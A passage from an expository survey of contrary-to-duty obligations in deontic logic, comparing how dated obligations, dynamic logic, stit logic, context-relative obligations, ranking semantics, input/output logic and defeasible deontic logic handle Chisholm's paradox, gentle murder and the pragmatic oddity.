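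In the models of van Eck and of Åqvist and Hoepelman, the possible courses of events form a tree. The branches that remain open on a given day are those with the same past, and what you ought to do depends on the best of them. On Monday you can still keep the promise. You keep it in the best open branches, and in the best branches where you keep it you don't apologise, so on Monday you ought not to apologise on Saturday. Once you have failed to help on Friday, every open branch contains the broken promise, and in the best of these you apologise. The obligations on each day are therefore:

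| Day | What is still open | What you ought to do |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | keeping or breaking the promise | help on Friday, and not apologise on Saturday |
| Friday, after you fail to help | apologising or not | apologise on Saturday |
| Saturday, until you meet her | apologising or not | apologise |

"You ought not to apologise on Saturday" holds on Monday, and "you ought to apologise on Saturday" holds from Friday. Both concern the same Saturday, but they don't conflict because they never hold at the same time. There is also no day on which you ought both to keep the promise and to apologise for breaking it. The violation is easy to express as Rt₁O(Rt₂k/⊤) ∧ Rt₂¬k, which means that on Monday you had an obligation to help on Friday, and on Friday you didn't help.

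The Friday result needs one more premise, Rt₂O(Rt₃a/Rt₂¬k), because the conditional obligation to apologise in the first table is in force on Monday and the inference requires one in force on Friday. Neither obligation implies the other, which seems right, since your friend could tell you on Thursday that she never wants to hear another apology. Anyone who writes dated norms therefore has to specify how long each one lasts.

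Prakken and Sergot raise a related problem about unconnected duties. Suppose you ought to go to a neighbour's birthday party and, later, to pay your taxes. You miss the party. All the branches that were best beforehand are now closed, and a new set becomes best, but nothing in the tree guarantees that you pay your taxes in these new branches. Missing the party doesn't cancel your duty to pay, so the new best branches should resemble the old ones as far as the breach allows, but the dates don't determine which branches those are.

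### Before, during and after the breach

The promise is an easy case because the apology comes after the breach. Meyer, Wieringa and Dignum, in *The Role of Deontic Logic in the Specification of Information Systems*, distinguish three versions of Chisholm's set by the order of the two acts:

| Version | When the second act is due | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | after the first | apologising for a broken promise |
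| Parallel | at the same time | murdering gently |
| Backward | before the first | telling the neighbours before helping them |

All three occur in overseas trade. A seller hands goods to a carrier and receives a bill of lading, a document that proves ownership. The seller then exchanges the bill for payment at a bank. The handover to the carrier is parallel, because the seller must not hand over the goods unless the carrier hands over the bill at the same time. The exchange at the bank is forward if we start from the seller's duty to send the bill, since the bank must then pay. It is backward if we start from the bank's duty to pay, since the seller must send the bill first.

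Adding dates helps much less with the backward version. It prevents a contradiction, but DeCew's complaint about Greenspan's rule applies here too, because by the time it is settled that Chisholm's man hasn't helped, it is too late for him to phone.

In the parallel version everything has the same date, and the outcome depends on whether the present counts as settled, as it does in many systems of Rönnedal's kind. If there is a dog at the cottage now, there is a dog now in every open branch, so "there ought to be no dog" is false now. The rule against dogs therefore contradicts the fact that there is a dog, even without the sentences about a warning sign. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy proves the full set inconsistent in these systems and adds that dating every sentence to the same moment doesn't help.

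Van Eck counts only what happened before the present moment as settled. While Smith is murdering Jones, the murder is not yet settled, so the prohibition on it still applies. That prohibition is consistent with an obligation to be gentle given the murder. But the dates contribute nothing to this solution, because the ranking of worlds separates gentle murders from brutal ones just as it did without them.

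### Separating acts from circumstances

Hector-Neri Castañeda's solution depends on distinguishing circumstances from acts. In "if you do not keep your promise, you ought to apologise", the first clause describes a circumstance, and the second names an act for you to do, which Castañeda called a *practition*. "You keep your promise" and "to keep your promise" are therefore different kinds of thing, despite their similar wording.

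This blocks one of the two inferences that produce the conflict:

1. You do not keep your promise. This is the circumstance in the conditional obligation to apologise, so you ought to apologise.
2. You ought to keep your promise. This obligation contains the act of keeping it, but the other conditional requires the circumstance that you keep it. So it doesn't follow that you ought not to apologise.

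Castañeda thus keeps factual detachment and gives up deontic detachment, so he cannot derive that, as of Monday, when you can still help, you ought not to apologise on Saturday.

The gentle murder paradox is harder for Castañeda to solve because the murder and the gentleness both belong to an act. According to Meyer and colleagues, he called it the deepest paradox in deontic logic for this reason, and put the emphasis on the adverb "gently" instead. Even if that works, it does not help with the white fence example, which involves no action.

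### Acts that lead to a violation

In 1988 John-Jules Meyer proposed a logic of obligatory acts based on dynamic logic, which computer scientists use to reason about programs. If α is an act, the formula [α]A means that A is true after every way of doing α. Meyer added a symbol V, "there is a violation", following an idea that Alan Ross Anderson had published in 1958. Writing −α for not doing α, the definitions are:

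- **Forbidden:** Fα means [α]V. Doing α always leads to a violation.
- **Obligatory:** Oα means [−α]V. Not doing α always leads to a violation.
- **Permitted:** Pα means ¬Fα. There is a way to do α without a violation.

Now let α be keeping the promise and β apologising. The norms are Oα, [α]O(−β) and [−α]Oβ. In words, you ought to keep the promise, after keeping it you ought not to apologise, and after not keeping it you ought to apologise. Two conclusions follow (the semicolon means "and then"):

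1. O(α ; −β): you ought to keep the promise and then not apologise.
2. [−α](V ∧ Oβ): if you do not keep it, there is a violation and you ought to apologise.

The obligations about apologising don't conflict because they hold in different states, one reached by keeping the promise and the other by breaking it. This solution only has to represent the order of the acts, not the times at which they occur.

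These definitions make the second norm in the gentle murder example redundant. Let m be murdering and g acting gently. The second norm, that Smith must either not murder or do it gently, amounts to F(m & −g), a ban on murdering ungently (& joins acts done together). This already follows from Fm, because doing a forbidden act together with anything else is also forbidden. Meyer therefore introduced several violation symbols. If a murder leads to V₁ and an ungentle murder also leads to V₂, the norms are independent, and a murderer commits one violation, or two if the murder is ungentle.

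The same device gives a version of Chisholm's example. With α for helping and β for telling, helping without telling first is one violation, F₂(−β ; α), and telling and then not helping is another, F₃(β ; −α). The second formula is equivalent to [β]O₃α, which means that once the man has told his neighbours, he ought to help them. That is sensible, but Chisholm's sentence runs in the other direction, from not helping to not telling. Meyer and colleagues concede that a closer translation would need a logic for reasoning backwards from an act to what should precede it.

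Defining an act as forbidden if it leads to a state with a violation also forbids unrelated acts between a breach and its repair. If your library book is overdue and you eat breakfast, the book is still overdue afterwards, so breakfast is forbidden. Meyer, in *Deontic Dynamic Logic* (2019), describes a refinement that compares the states before and after an act. Returning the book removes the violation, while eating breakfast leaves it in place. This comparison suits repair norms well, since many of them are meant to get people from a state with a violation to one without.

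### Stating that somebody failed to act

Meyer's original system has no formula for Chisholm's fourth sentence, that the man does not help. The formula [−α]Oβ describes only what would hold if he didn't help, so it can be true whether or not he helps. Meyer and colleagues leave the fourth sentence out, on the grounds that dynamic logic is hypothetical and what actually happens is not really important.

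Meyer also suggested a predicate DONE, so that DONE(−α) means that the man has not done α. This supplies the missing sentence, but the Encyclopedia derives from the extended set an obligation both to keep the promise and to apologise for breaking it.

### Anglberger's proof

A more serious objection comes from Anglberger's *Dynamic deontic logic and its paradoxes* (2008). Suppose we add to Meyer's logic the axiom that nobody is ever obliged both to do something and not to do it, ¬O(β & −β). It then follows that no possible act is forbidden:

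| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fα → F(α & β) | a forbidden act remains forbidden in combination with another |
| 2 | Fα → F(α ; β) | line 1, treating "α, then β" as the same act as "α, but not α followed by −β" |
| 3 | Fα → [α]Fβ | line 2: a sequence is forbidden when its first act makes its second forbidden |
| 4 | Fα → [α](Oβ ∧ O(−β)) | line 3, applied to −β and to β |
| 5 | Fα → [α]O(β & −β) | line 4, combining the obligations |
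| 6 | [α]¬O(β & −β) | the added axiom, which holds in every state |
| 7 | Fα → [α]⊥ | lines 5 and 6, where ⊥ is a contradiction |

No state contains a contradiction, so [α]⊥ is true only if α leads to no state, which means nobody can do α. Line 7 therefore implies that murder is forbidden only if it is impossible.

Line 3 is a problem even without the extra axiom, because it means that after a forbidden act, every act is forbidden. Since breaking the promise is forbidden, it follows that after breaking it you ought to apologise and also ought not to. The contrary-to-duty norm is then redundant, as it was in standard deontic logic when O covered the whole conditional. Anglberger adds in *Alternative Reductions for Dynamic Deontic Logics* that using several violation symbols does not help, because the proof works for each of them.

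Meyer replies that line 2 is not valid in his original system. In its algebra of acts, "α" stands for any course of action that begins with α, which includes doing α and then β. Two descriptions can therefore cover the same courses of action but differ in when to check for a violation. Whether a violation caused by α remains after β depends on β; returning a stolen bicycle, for instance, may remove the violation caused by stealing it. The original semantics keeps track of this, so Anglberger's proof applies only to a simplified version of the logic.

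The reply answers the proof, but the original system is awkward to work with. If doing α takes a minute and so does not doing it, the choice "do α or don't" should take a minute too, but in the semantics it is no step. Many later authors avoid such problems by allowing negation only for the simplest acts.

Meyer's reply also leaves a paradox, due to Ron van der Meyden, that follows from the definition of permission and basic dynamic logic alone. If there is a way to shoot the president after which you may remain silent, then you may shoot the president and remain silent. This follows because permission, as defined, depends only on the final state. Van der Meyden instead classifies each single step as permitted or not, and counts a sequence as permitted if every step in it is.

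Anglberger instead changes the definition of "forbidden". He imagines a pilot whose plane is bound to crash. The pilot can attempt a crash landing, which may save some passengers, or do nothing, which will kill them all. Both lead to a bad state, but only doing nothing seems forbidden. So he ranks violations by severity and calls an act forbidden if it may lead to a violation, the agent can refrain from it, and refraining may turn out better than anything the act can lead to. The new definition removes the known paradoxes, though Anglberger leaves open whether it creates new ones.

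### Seeing to it that

Paul Bartha's 1993 solution uses "stit" logic, named after the phrase "sees to it that". Let [i: A] mean that agent i sees to it that A. Bartha holds that a practical obligation must connect a particular agent to an action, so O applies only to sentences of this kind:

O[i: A] means that it is settled that if i does not see to it that A, there is wrongdoing.

Unlike Meyer's original system, Bartha's can express the breach, as ¬[i: k], "you do not see to it that you keep your promise". The four sentences about the promise are consistent in Bartha's system, but it is less clear that they are independent, because both conditionals stand inside O, like the translation of the late-book rule that followed from the duty to return the book. The formulas contain no dates, so the same pattern would fit gentle murder and Chisholm's neighbours, with the same doubt about independence.

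### Obligations without an agent

Rönnedal gives an example that none of these action logics can easily express. You are about to drive off, and the car doors ought to be closed once you are inside. If they are not closed, a warning light ought to come on as soon as possible afterwards. If they are closed, the light ought to stay off. The doors are not closed. This is hard to express in an action logic because the obligation concerning the light doesn't mention anyone who has to act.

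A defender of the action approach could say that the sentence has a hidden agent, so that the car or its warning system ought to see to it that the light comes on. The Encyclopedia questions whether a warning system can have obligations, and whether the new sentence means the same as the old one. The manufacturer is a better candidate, but its duty is to build a car with a working light, which it can fulfil years before anyone leaves a door open. The other reply is that obligations without agents are meaningless, so there is no paradox to solve. This is hard to accept, because any driver understands the original sentence.

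Dated obligations handle the example easily, because the door and the light come at different times, just like the promise and the apology.

Meyer and colleagues accept that some norms concern states, and give these a separate logic with several obligation operators. In their example, there should be no error in a computer system, there should be a warning if there is an error, and there should be no warning otherwise. Each norm gets its own operator, so "there ought to be a warning" and "there ought to be no warning" do not contradict each other. This works even when the error and the warning are simultaneous, so it also covers the dog and its sign. But norms with different operators never conflict, so the logic would also accept two rules that really are incompatible.

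### Which cases each method solves

| Method | Promise and apology | Gentle murder | Chisholm's neighbours | Car door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated obligations | solved | dates do not help | consistent, but the duty not to tell comes too late | solved |
| Acts separate from circumstances | consistent, with only the duty to apologise | not solved | consistent, but he must not tell even while he can still go | not solved |
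| Dynamic logic with several violations | solved, except for stating the breach | solved, with the same exception | only as bans on sequences of acts | needs the separate logic of states |
| Seeing to it that | consistent, independence unclear | the same doubt | the same doubt | not solved |

Attaching dates to obligations is the most convincing solution when the repair comes after the breach, as with most fines and apologies. When they happen at the same time, the successful treatments all distinguish better violations from worse ones. Van Eck ranks worlds, and Meyer gives the brutal murderer a second violation. A logic that adds time or action therefore still needs a ranking of better and worse.

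## Violations, exceptions and obligations relative to a context

Ranking can separate better violations from worse ones, but first somebody has to establish that there was a violation. This can be hard to see, because an exception to a rule and a norm about breaking the rule often have the same "if ... then" form. Prakken and Sergot bring out the difference by adding a third rule to their holiday cottage example:

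1. Fences are forbidden.
2. If there is a fence, it must be white.
3. If the cottage is by the sea, it may have a fence.

Suppose two owners have white fences, one by the sea and one inland. The seaside owner has broken no rule, because rule 1 does not apply to her cottage. The inland owner has complied with rule 2 but broken rule 1, which still applies to his cottage, so he has to pay any fine for fences. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* has a similar pair of rules, in which owning a dog overrides the ban on fences, while breaking the ban triggers a duty to have a white fence.

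### How a violation disappears

In the early 1990s some logicians treated contrary-to-duty norms with non-monotonic logic, in which new information can make us withdraw a conclusion. In their proposals, the secondary obligation blocks the derivation of the primary one, so the two never conflict. Prakken and Sergot object that this treats rule 2 like rule 3. Once there is a fence inland, we can no longer derive that there must be no fence, so we cannot identify a violation or justify the fine. Nobody could ever break rule 1, because putting up a fence would cancel it.

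Parent calls this disappearance of an obligation the *drowning effect*. To avoid it, a logic must distinguish conditional norms that cancel a rule from those that only regulate breaches of it. Van der Torre and Tan (2013), in *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations*, illustrate the problem with three norms: there should be no fence; if there is a fence, it should be white; and next to a cliff, there should be a white fence. The problem is to determine whether a given white fence violates the first norm or is an exception to it.

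They answer that it is a violation unless a more specific obligation overrides the ban. Their motive is legal, as offenders should have as few chances as possible to excuse their conduct as exceptional. If there is a cliff, the second norm *cancels* the ban. If there isn't, the third norm only *overshadows* the ban, which remains in force, so the owner has to pay.

In one deontic logic, each new norm changes a ranking of worlds by how ideal they are. If a new norm conflicts with an earlier one, a second ranking, by normality, makes the worlds that satisfy the new norm's condition exceptional. This works only if the general norm comes before the specific one, so using the logic requires checking every order in which the norms could arrive, which is 3,628,800 orders for ten norms.

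### What the agent takes as given

Prakken and Sergot's own solution makes obligations relative to a *context*, meaning whatever an agent treats as given when deciding what to do. Someone choosing how to kill takes it as given that he will kill. In that context he ought to kill gently, and O(g/k) expresses this. But lawgivers don't have to take the killing as given, and they can still forbid it however determined he is.

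Contexts can also be nested. *Contrary-to-duty Obligations* (Repplinger, 2010) gives the example of children who should not cycle on the street. If they cycle, they should keep to the left, and if they are not on the left, they should at least keep to the extreme right. "Cycling, but not on the left" is forbidden within the context "cycling", which is itself forbidden.

An ordinary conditional obligation takes effect as soon as its condition is true. Prakken and Sergot's example is the cottage rule "if there is no dog, there must be no warning sign". When there is no dog, the obligation to have no sign holds unconditionally. By contrast, the obligation in "if there is a dog, there must be a sign" remains relative to the context of having a dog, unless the dog's presence is objectively settled. The owner's decision to keep the dog is not enough to settle it.

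They therefore give Chisholm's two conditionals different logical forms, contrary to the uniformity requirement. They defend this by arguing that one is a primary obligation and the other is not. They also accept that the presence of a dog alone does not yield an unconditional obligation to have a sign, although many logicians require that it does.

Contextual obligations also differ from what the philosopher W. D. Ross called *prima facie* duties, which can compete. Suppose you have promised to visit a friend for tea, but your mother falls ill and needs you to do her shopping. You have to decide which duty matters more. A murderer doesn't have to weigh the duty not to kill against the duty to kill gently. Both apply, and if he kills gently, a court can still punish him for killing.

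Competing reasons can still arise within a context. Suppose you should not mention a friend's personal problem in front of him, but you do. You may then have reasons to apologise and reasons to let the matter rest. Weighing them determines what you should do given that you have mentioned it, but does not change the original duty.

### Carrying obligations up and down

Separating contexts prevents contradictions, but it can also hide real conflicts. Prakken and Sergot's "considerate assassin" is subject to three rules:

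- Do not kill.
- Do not offer anyone a cigarette.
- If you kill, offer the victim a cigarette first.

These rules have the same form as the cottage rules that ban dogs and warning signs but require a sign if there is a dog. They are again consistent in the ranking semantics, and Prakken and Sergot accept this as one reading. On another reading, the ban on cigarettes was meant to cover killers too. The third rule then conflicts with the ban, because a rule about one violation should respect the other norms in force.

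In earlier work they had tried to capture this with two principles. Repplinger states both in symbols, which in the notation used here become:

**Up:** PA → (O(B/A) → OB)

**Down:** (◇(A ∧ B) ∧ ◇(¬A ∧ ¬B)) → (OB → O(B/A))

Up is the principle that if A is permitted and B is obligatory in context A, then B is obligatory in general. It is meant to let a context introduce a new obligation only when the context involves a violation.

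Down applies a general obligation B to context A provided that B can be complied with inside A and violated outside it. The ban on offering cigarettes meets both conditions, since one can kill without offering a cigarette and offer a cigarette without killing. So the assassin ought not to offer one even given that he kills, which contradicts the third rule.

The gentle murder example remains consistent. The ban on killing fails the first condition because nobody can comply with it while killing. That ban implies a ban on killing gently, which fails the second condition because nobody can kill gently without killing.

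### Where the principles fail

Down fails for any two unrelated duties. Suppose you ought to return a book and ought to water a neighbour's plants, and take the context in which you do exactly one of these. In this context you can return the book, and outside it you can fail to return the book by doing neither. Down therefore implies that you ought to return the book in this context, and likewise that you ought to water the plants. So given that you do exactly one, you ought to do both, which is impossible.

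Prakken and Sergot prove that a ranking semantics with Down cannot contain any two logically independent obligations. Adjusting the conditions does not remove this limit, because whether one duty carries over depends on all the others.

Up fails in the ranking semantics too. Suppose you may drive, and if you drive, you ought to wear a seat belt. Up would then imply that you ought to wear one even while walking. A weaker version of Up holds. If A is permitted and B is obligatory given A, then B is at least permitted.

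The next attempt ranks worlds by the obligations each one violates, giving priority to obligations from wider contexts. This exposes the conflict in the assassin's rules, but it also makes the gentle murder example inconsistent, because the ban on killing implies a general ban on killing gently, which conflicts with the duty to be gentle if one kills.

Their last proposal is to count violations only of obligations that the rules state explicitly. In their example, "there must be no dog" and "if there is a dog, it must be a poodle" are consistent. Adding "there must be no poodle" makes them inconsistent, even though it already follows from the first rule. With explicit obligations, a form of Down holds again, but a further duty can undo its conclusions. If you have broken one duty and can no longer fulfil both of the remaining two, neither carries over automatically.

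Prakken and Sergot say they avoided this step for as long as possible, and they leave much of the logic unfinished. One awkward consequence is that a handbook would contradict the poodle rule if it banned dogs and then, for clarity, listed poodles among the banned breeds, but not if it stated the same ban without the list.

In *Two-Phase Deontic Logic*, van der Torre and Tan instead control the order of inferences. The gentle murder paradox arises when we weaken "do not kill" to "do not kill gently" and then add the condition "if you kill". They allow conditions to be added only before any weakening, and only if one can still comply under them. This blocks the inference, but here too the conclusions depend on how the norms are worded. Suppose a single norm tells Smith to drive on the right and not to kill. If he kills, he can't comply with the whole norm, so we can't infer that he should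 still drive on the right, as we could if the code stated two separate norms.

### Asparagus as a prohibited exception

The weaker version of Up causes a different problem when the conditional norm is an exception. Stated the other way round, it reads:

(O¬B ∧ O(B/A)) → O¬A

If B is forbidden in general but obligatory given A, then A is forbidden. This inference is right for a fence that must be white, but it also forbids asparagus in Horty's example, where eating with your fingers is forbidden in general but obligatory if you are served asparagus. Parent calls this the "fallacy of the prohibited exception" and compares it to a category mistake, like calling the number two blue.

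Horty's example also includes a rule that you ought to put your napkin on your lap. This rule should still apply when you are served asparagus, since the exception is only to the rule against eating with your fingers. The logic therefore has to keep the napkin rule in the asparagus context but drop the finger rule. Horty doubted in 2014 that a ranking semantics could do this, because being served asparagus does not seem to be a reason to turn to non-ideal worlds.

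Some later ranking methods have the same fault. Parent reports that James Delgrande's 2020 account avoids it, but only by giving up the general rule against eating with fingers. This is another case of drowning, and here the rule no longer applies even to people eating soup.

### Parent's two rankings

Parent's reply, published in 2026, derives two rankings from two explicit lists. One list contains the obligations, and the other contains statements about what is normal, such as "normally, there is no asparagus". A norm overrides another when it meets three conditions:

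1. The two norms require incompatible things.
2. The overriding norm has a more specific condition.
3. It is possible to comply with the overridden norm when the overriding norm's condition holds.

The third condition, which Parent takes from a 1995 paper by Tan and van der Torre, stops a contrary-to-duty norm from counting as an exception to the norm whose breach it regulates. "If you kill, kill gently" meets the first two conditions relative to "do not kill" but fails the third, because nobody can refrain from killing while killing. The asparagus norm meets all three, since a person can eat asparagus with a fork.

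A world violates a norm if it meets the norm's condition but not its requirement, and no overriding norm applies. Parent ranks worlds by the norms they violate, as in Chisholm's case. Eating asparagus with your fingers violates no norm, so it is as good as eating soup with a spoon.

In the normality ranking, by contrast, an exception remains abnormal even when it behaves as expected. Birds normally fly and penguins normally don't, so a penguin that stays on the ground is less normal than a flying sparrow, and a flying penguin is less normal still. The ranking therefore counts departures from general expectations but gives priority to departures from more specific ones.

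The truth condition uses both rankings: O(B/A) is true when there is a most normal world with both A and B such that no most normal world with A but without B is at least as good. This gives the results Horty wanted for his rules. You ought not to eat with your fingers, you ought to use your napkin even with asparagus, and nobody ought to withhold the asparagus.

### The cottage rules in this semantics

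The cottage rules test violations and exceptions together. Parent leaves permissions that act as exceptions to future work, so the "may" in the seaside rule has to give way to an obligation like the one about the cliff:

- N1: There ought to be no fence.
- N2: If there is a cliff, there ought to be a fence.
- N3: If there is a fence, there ought to be a white fence.

Normally, there is no cliff. N2 overrides N1, because an owner next to a cliff could still do without a fence. N3 does not override N1, because nobody can have a fence and comply with N1. The violations are:

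| | No fence | White fence | Fence of another colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cliff (more normal) | none | N1 | N1 and N3 |
| Cliff (less normal) | N2 | none | N3 |

The white fence away from the cliff violates N1, so its owner owes the fine. The white fence on the cliff violates nothing. The obligations follow in four steps:

1. To test O(no fence), compare only worlds without a cliff, since these are the most normal both with and without a fence. Having no fence violates nothing, and every fence violates N1. So there ought to be no fence, even if somebody has put one up.
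2. Given a cliff, a white fence violates nothing and having no fence violates N2. So there ought to be a fence.
3. Given a fence, the most normal worlds again have no cliff. A white fence violates only N1, while any other colour also violates N3. So the fence ought to be white.
4. A cliff with a white fence is as good as any world without a cliff. So the cliff is not forbidden.

The first step depends on the assumption that cliffs are unusual. Without it, the comparison would include the white fence on the cliff, which ranks equally with having no fence and no cliff, so the general ban on fences would no longer hold. "If there is no cliff, there ought to be no fence" would still be true, but the general ban holds only where its exceptions are rare.

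The considerate assassin example shows a more serious limit of the definition of overriding. "If you kill, offer a cigarette" is more specific than "do not offer cigarettes", and a killer could still comply with the ban. Under Parent's definition, the more specific rule therefore overrides the ban, and a killer who offers a cigarette violates only the rule against killing. That is reasonable if the more specific rule is meant as an exception, but the definition gives the same result even when the ban is declared to have no exceptions.

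In Belzer's story of the secret, the same definition gives a result that is hard to accept. "If you tell Gorbachev, tell Reagan" overrides "don't tell Reagan", and "if you tell Reagan, tell Gorbachev" overrides "don't tell Gorbachev". Someone who tells both men therefore violates nothing and does as well as someone who keeps the secret. The third condition does not prevent this, because it only stops a contrary-to-duty norm from overriding the duty whose breach triggers it, and here each norm overrides the other duty.

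## The pragmatic oddity and logics built on explicit rules

A logic can combine norms badly even when it is clear which ones apply and which ones somebody has broken. Suppose you promised to help a friend and didn't, so you ought to apologise. Many systems then conclude that you ought both to keep the promise and to apologise for not keeping it. Prakken and Sergot named this the pragmatic oddity in 1996.

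### Three steps to the oddity

Let k be "you keep your promise" and a "you apologise for not keeping it".

| Line | Formula | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ok | you ought to keep the promise |
| 2 | ¬k → Oa | if you do not, you ought to apologise |
| 3 | ¬k | you do not keep it |
| 4 | Oa | lines 2 and 3, by factual detachment |
| 5 | O(k ∧ a) | lines 1 and 4, by joining |

The last step uses the principle (OA ∧ OB) → O(A ∧ B), which logicians call aggregation. The derivation also needs the duty to keep the promise to remain in force after the breach, and it needs factual detachment. A logic that gives up any one of the three avoids the oddity:

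| What the logic gives up | Examples | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| the primary duty, after the breach | Bonevac; Loewer and Belzer; dated obligations | the current obligations no longer include the broken duty |
| factual detachment | the Hansson–Lewis ranking; Prakken and Sergot's contexts | the breach alone yields no unconditional duty to apologise |
| none of the three | Mott; Meyer's logic with DONE | the oddity follows |

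Carmo and Jones avoid it in another way, by using separate operators for ideal and actual obligations.

The remaining step is joining, which combines two obligations into one. *Avoiding Pragmatic Oddity* (Governatori, Colombo Tosatto and Rotolo, 2022) describes a logic by Lou Goble in which each obligation corresponds to a separate norm with its own set of ideal worlds, so two obligations never combine. But people often need to combine them. Suppose you ought to send a form by post or by email, and you ought not to send it by email. To conclude that you ought to post it, you have to combine the two obligations. Governatori and colleagues therefore want to restrict joining without abolishing it.

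### Is the conclusion false or only odd?

The word "pragmatic" suggests that the conclusion may be true but misleading. On this view, "you ought to keep your promise and apologise for not keeping it" states two real obligations but sounds like a single plan. The oddity is harmless because a listener can separate the two obligations.

This defence fails if O refers to ideal worlds. O(k ∧ a) then means that in every ideal world you keep the promise and apologise for not keeping it. This is false, because no ideal world contains such an apology. If apologising for a breach implies that there was one, k ∧ a is a contradiction, and the formula makes it obligatory.

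The dog example involves no contradiction, since a cottage can have a warning sign without a dog. But such a cottage isn't ideal, because it breaks the rule that there must be no sign if there is no dog.

Governatori and Rotolo (2019), in *A Computational Model for Pragmatic Oddity*, object only to the joint obligation, because nobody can comply with it, and see nothing odd in the two duties being in force together. This explains the oddity in the promise example, but in the dog example the owner can comply by removing the dog and putting up a sign. In both examples, the second duty exists only because the first was breached, so it doesn't belong in a description of how things should have been.

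### Obligations computed from a list of rules

Some logics dispense with ideal worlds and compute obligations directly from a list of rules. One motive is David Makinson's 1999 argument that norms are neither true nor false. A library's rule about late books can be in force or not, and borrowers can respect it or ignore it, but it doesn't describe anything. Yet people draw conclusions from such rules, a puzzle known as Jørgensen's dilemma. Pigozzi and van der Torre, in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, argue that norms, rather than ideality or preference, should be central to the semantics. The task is then to work out which obligations result from a set of conditional norms and a condition that nobody can change.

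Makinson and Leendert van der Torre's input/output logic, from 2000, does this with pairs of sentences. The pair (a, x) stands for the norm "if a, then x ought to be the case". The condition comes first, unlike in O(B/A), and the pair has no truth value. The facts are the input and the obligations are the output. The simplest version has three steps:

1. Take the facts and everything that follows from them.
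2. Collect x from every pair (a, x) whose condition a is among these sentences.
3. Add everything that follows from the collected sentences.

The output is Cn(N(Cn(A))), where A is the set of facts, Cn adds all logical consequences, and N(...) collects the contents of the norms whose conditions hold.

Makinson and van der Torre defined four operations of this kind. *Reusable* output feeds obligations back in as input, which gives deontic detachment. Another operation allows reasoning by cases. If one rule requires a sign when there is a dog and another requires a sign when there is a bull, a sign is required even if we know only that there is a dog or a bull. The fourth operation combines both features.

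In these logics, a fact does not automatically become an obligation, because only the contents of norms enter the output. Makinson wanted to get rid of identity, O(A/A), and succeeded in general, but not for gentle murder. If k now means "Smith murders Jones" and g means "he is gentle", the norm is (k, k ∧ g). Given k, the output contains k ∧ g and therefore k, so if Smith murders Jones, it still follows that he ought to murder him.

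In input/output logic, strengthening of the antecedent always holds, because an extra fact can trigger more norms but never fewer. The ranking semantics solved Chisholm's paradox by rejecting this inference, so input/output logic needs another way to handle broken duties.

### Chisholm's rules with and without a constraint

Chisholm's three norms become (⊤, h), (h, t) and (¬h, ¬t), where h means "he helps his neighbours" and t means "he tells them he is coming". The input is ¬h. In 2001 Makinson and van der Torre added a constraint, which works as follows:

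1. Find every set of norms from the list whose output is consistent with the facts.
2. Keep the maximal sets, those that become inconsistent with the facts if we add any other norm from the list.
3. Compute the output of each maximal set.

Any set that contains (⊤, h) has h in its output, which contradicts the fact ¬h. The other two norms can stay, because without (⊤, h) nothing triggers (h, t). So there is one maximal set, and its output contains ¬t but not h. The results are:

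| Method | Norms that take effect | What he ought to do |
|---|---|---|
| Simple output | (⊤, h) and (¬h, ¬t) | help, and not tell |
| Reusable output | all three | help, tell and not tell, and therefore everything |
| Simple or reusable output, with the constraint | (¬h, ¬t) | not tell |

Simple output is consistent here, but it produces the oddity because its obligations include "help and do not tell". Reusable output reproduces Chisholm's contradiction. With the constraint, both kinds of output give the advice he needs.

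A list of norms can have more than one maximal set, as in Belzer's story of the secret. Let r be "you tell Reagan" and g "you tell Gorbachev". The norms are (⊤, ¬r), (⊤, ¬g), (g, r) and (r, g), and you have told Gorbachev. The fact g excludes (⊤, ¬g). The norms (⊤, ¬r) and (g, r) cannot both stay, because the first forbids telling Reagan and the second now requires it, so there are two maximal sets, each containing one of them. A cautious reasoner accepts only what both sets support and derives no obligation about Reagan, while a bold one accepts what either supports and derives both obligations. To conclude that you should tell Reagan, we have to add a priority for (g, r), just as the ranking semantics needed a separate judgement.

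The considerate assassin's rules split in the same way. Given a killing, one maximal set contains the ban on offering cigarettes and another contains the duty to offer one. The constraint reveals this conflict, which the ranking semantics did not show.

### Detecting the violation

The constraint removes the duty to help from the output, so the constrained output alone can't show that the man has broken that duty. Parent and van der Torre (2017), in a survey of detachment in normative systems, list violation detection and factual detachment among ten desirable properties of a method for reasoning with norms. Input/output logic can provide both if we compute the output twice, first without the constraint and then with it. The unconstrained output contains h, which contradicts the fact ¬h, so there is a violation. The constrained output contains ¬t, so he ought not to tell.

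Reusable output does not work for the first of these calculations. When the man stays at home, the output contains every sentence, so every fact counts as a violation.

This procedure keeps the broken duty and the new duty on separate lists. Sometimes we want them on one list, as when a court has to consider both the breach and what the offender still owes. The unconstrained list contains both duties, but it also contains the oddity. For the promise, the norms are (⊤, k) and (¬k, a), and from the input ¬k we get k ∧ a. To keep both duties on one list without this result, we have to restrict when duties can be joined.

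In *The pragmatic oddity in a norm-based semantics*, Parent and van der Torre (2017) address the problem using a semantics based on norms. They give sound and complete proof systems for their logics, meaning that the rules of proof yield exactly the conclusions that the semantics supports. Governatori and Rotolo credit them with the idea of joining two obligations only if neither depends on a violation of the other, and build this idea into a logic that can also handle exceptions and conflicts between rules.

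### How defeasible deontic logic works

A theory in defeasible deontic logic consists of facts, rules and a priority relation between rules. Governatori and colleagues illustrate the main types of rule:

- A **constitutive** rule defines a status: a person under 18 is a minor.
- A **prescriptive** rule creates an obligation: a vehicle at a red light must stop.
- A **permissive** rule creates a permission: in an emergency, a vehicle may go through a red light.

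The last two rules conflict when an ambulance is on a call, and giving the permissive rule priority resolves the conflict. Rules also differ in strength. A strict rule always yields its conclusion, a defeasible rule yields it unless something defeats it, and a *defeater* only blocks the opposite conclusion. A prescriptive rule may list several obligations in order, each after the first taking effect when someone violates the one before it.

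To prove an obligation, we first find a rule for it whose conditions we have already proved. We must then show that every rule for the opposite obligation either has a condition that fails or is defeated by a stronger rule. If two applicable rules conflict and neither has priority, we can prove neither obligation, so the logic is *sceptical*, like the cautious reasoner in Belzer's case.

Write ⇒ₒ for a prescriptive rule, d for "there is a dog" and s for "there is a warning sign". The cottage has two rules, ⇒ₒ ¬d and d ⇒ₒ s, and one fact, d. A proof then runs:

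| Line | Conclusion | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | O¬d | the rule against dogs |
| 2 | d | fact |
| 3 | Os | line 2 and the rule about signs |

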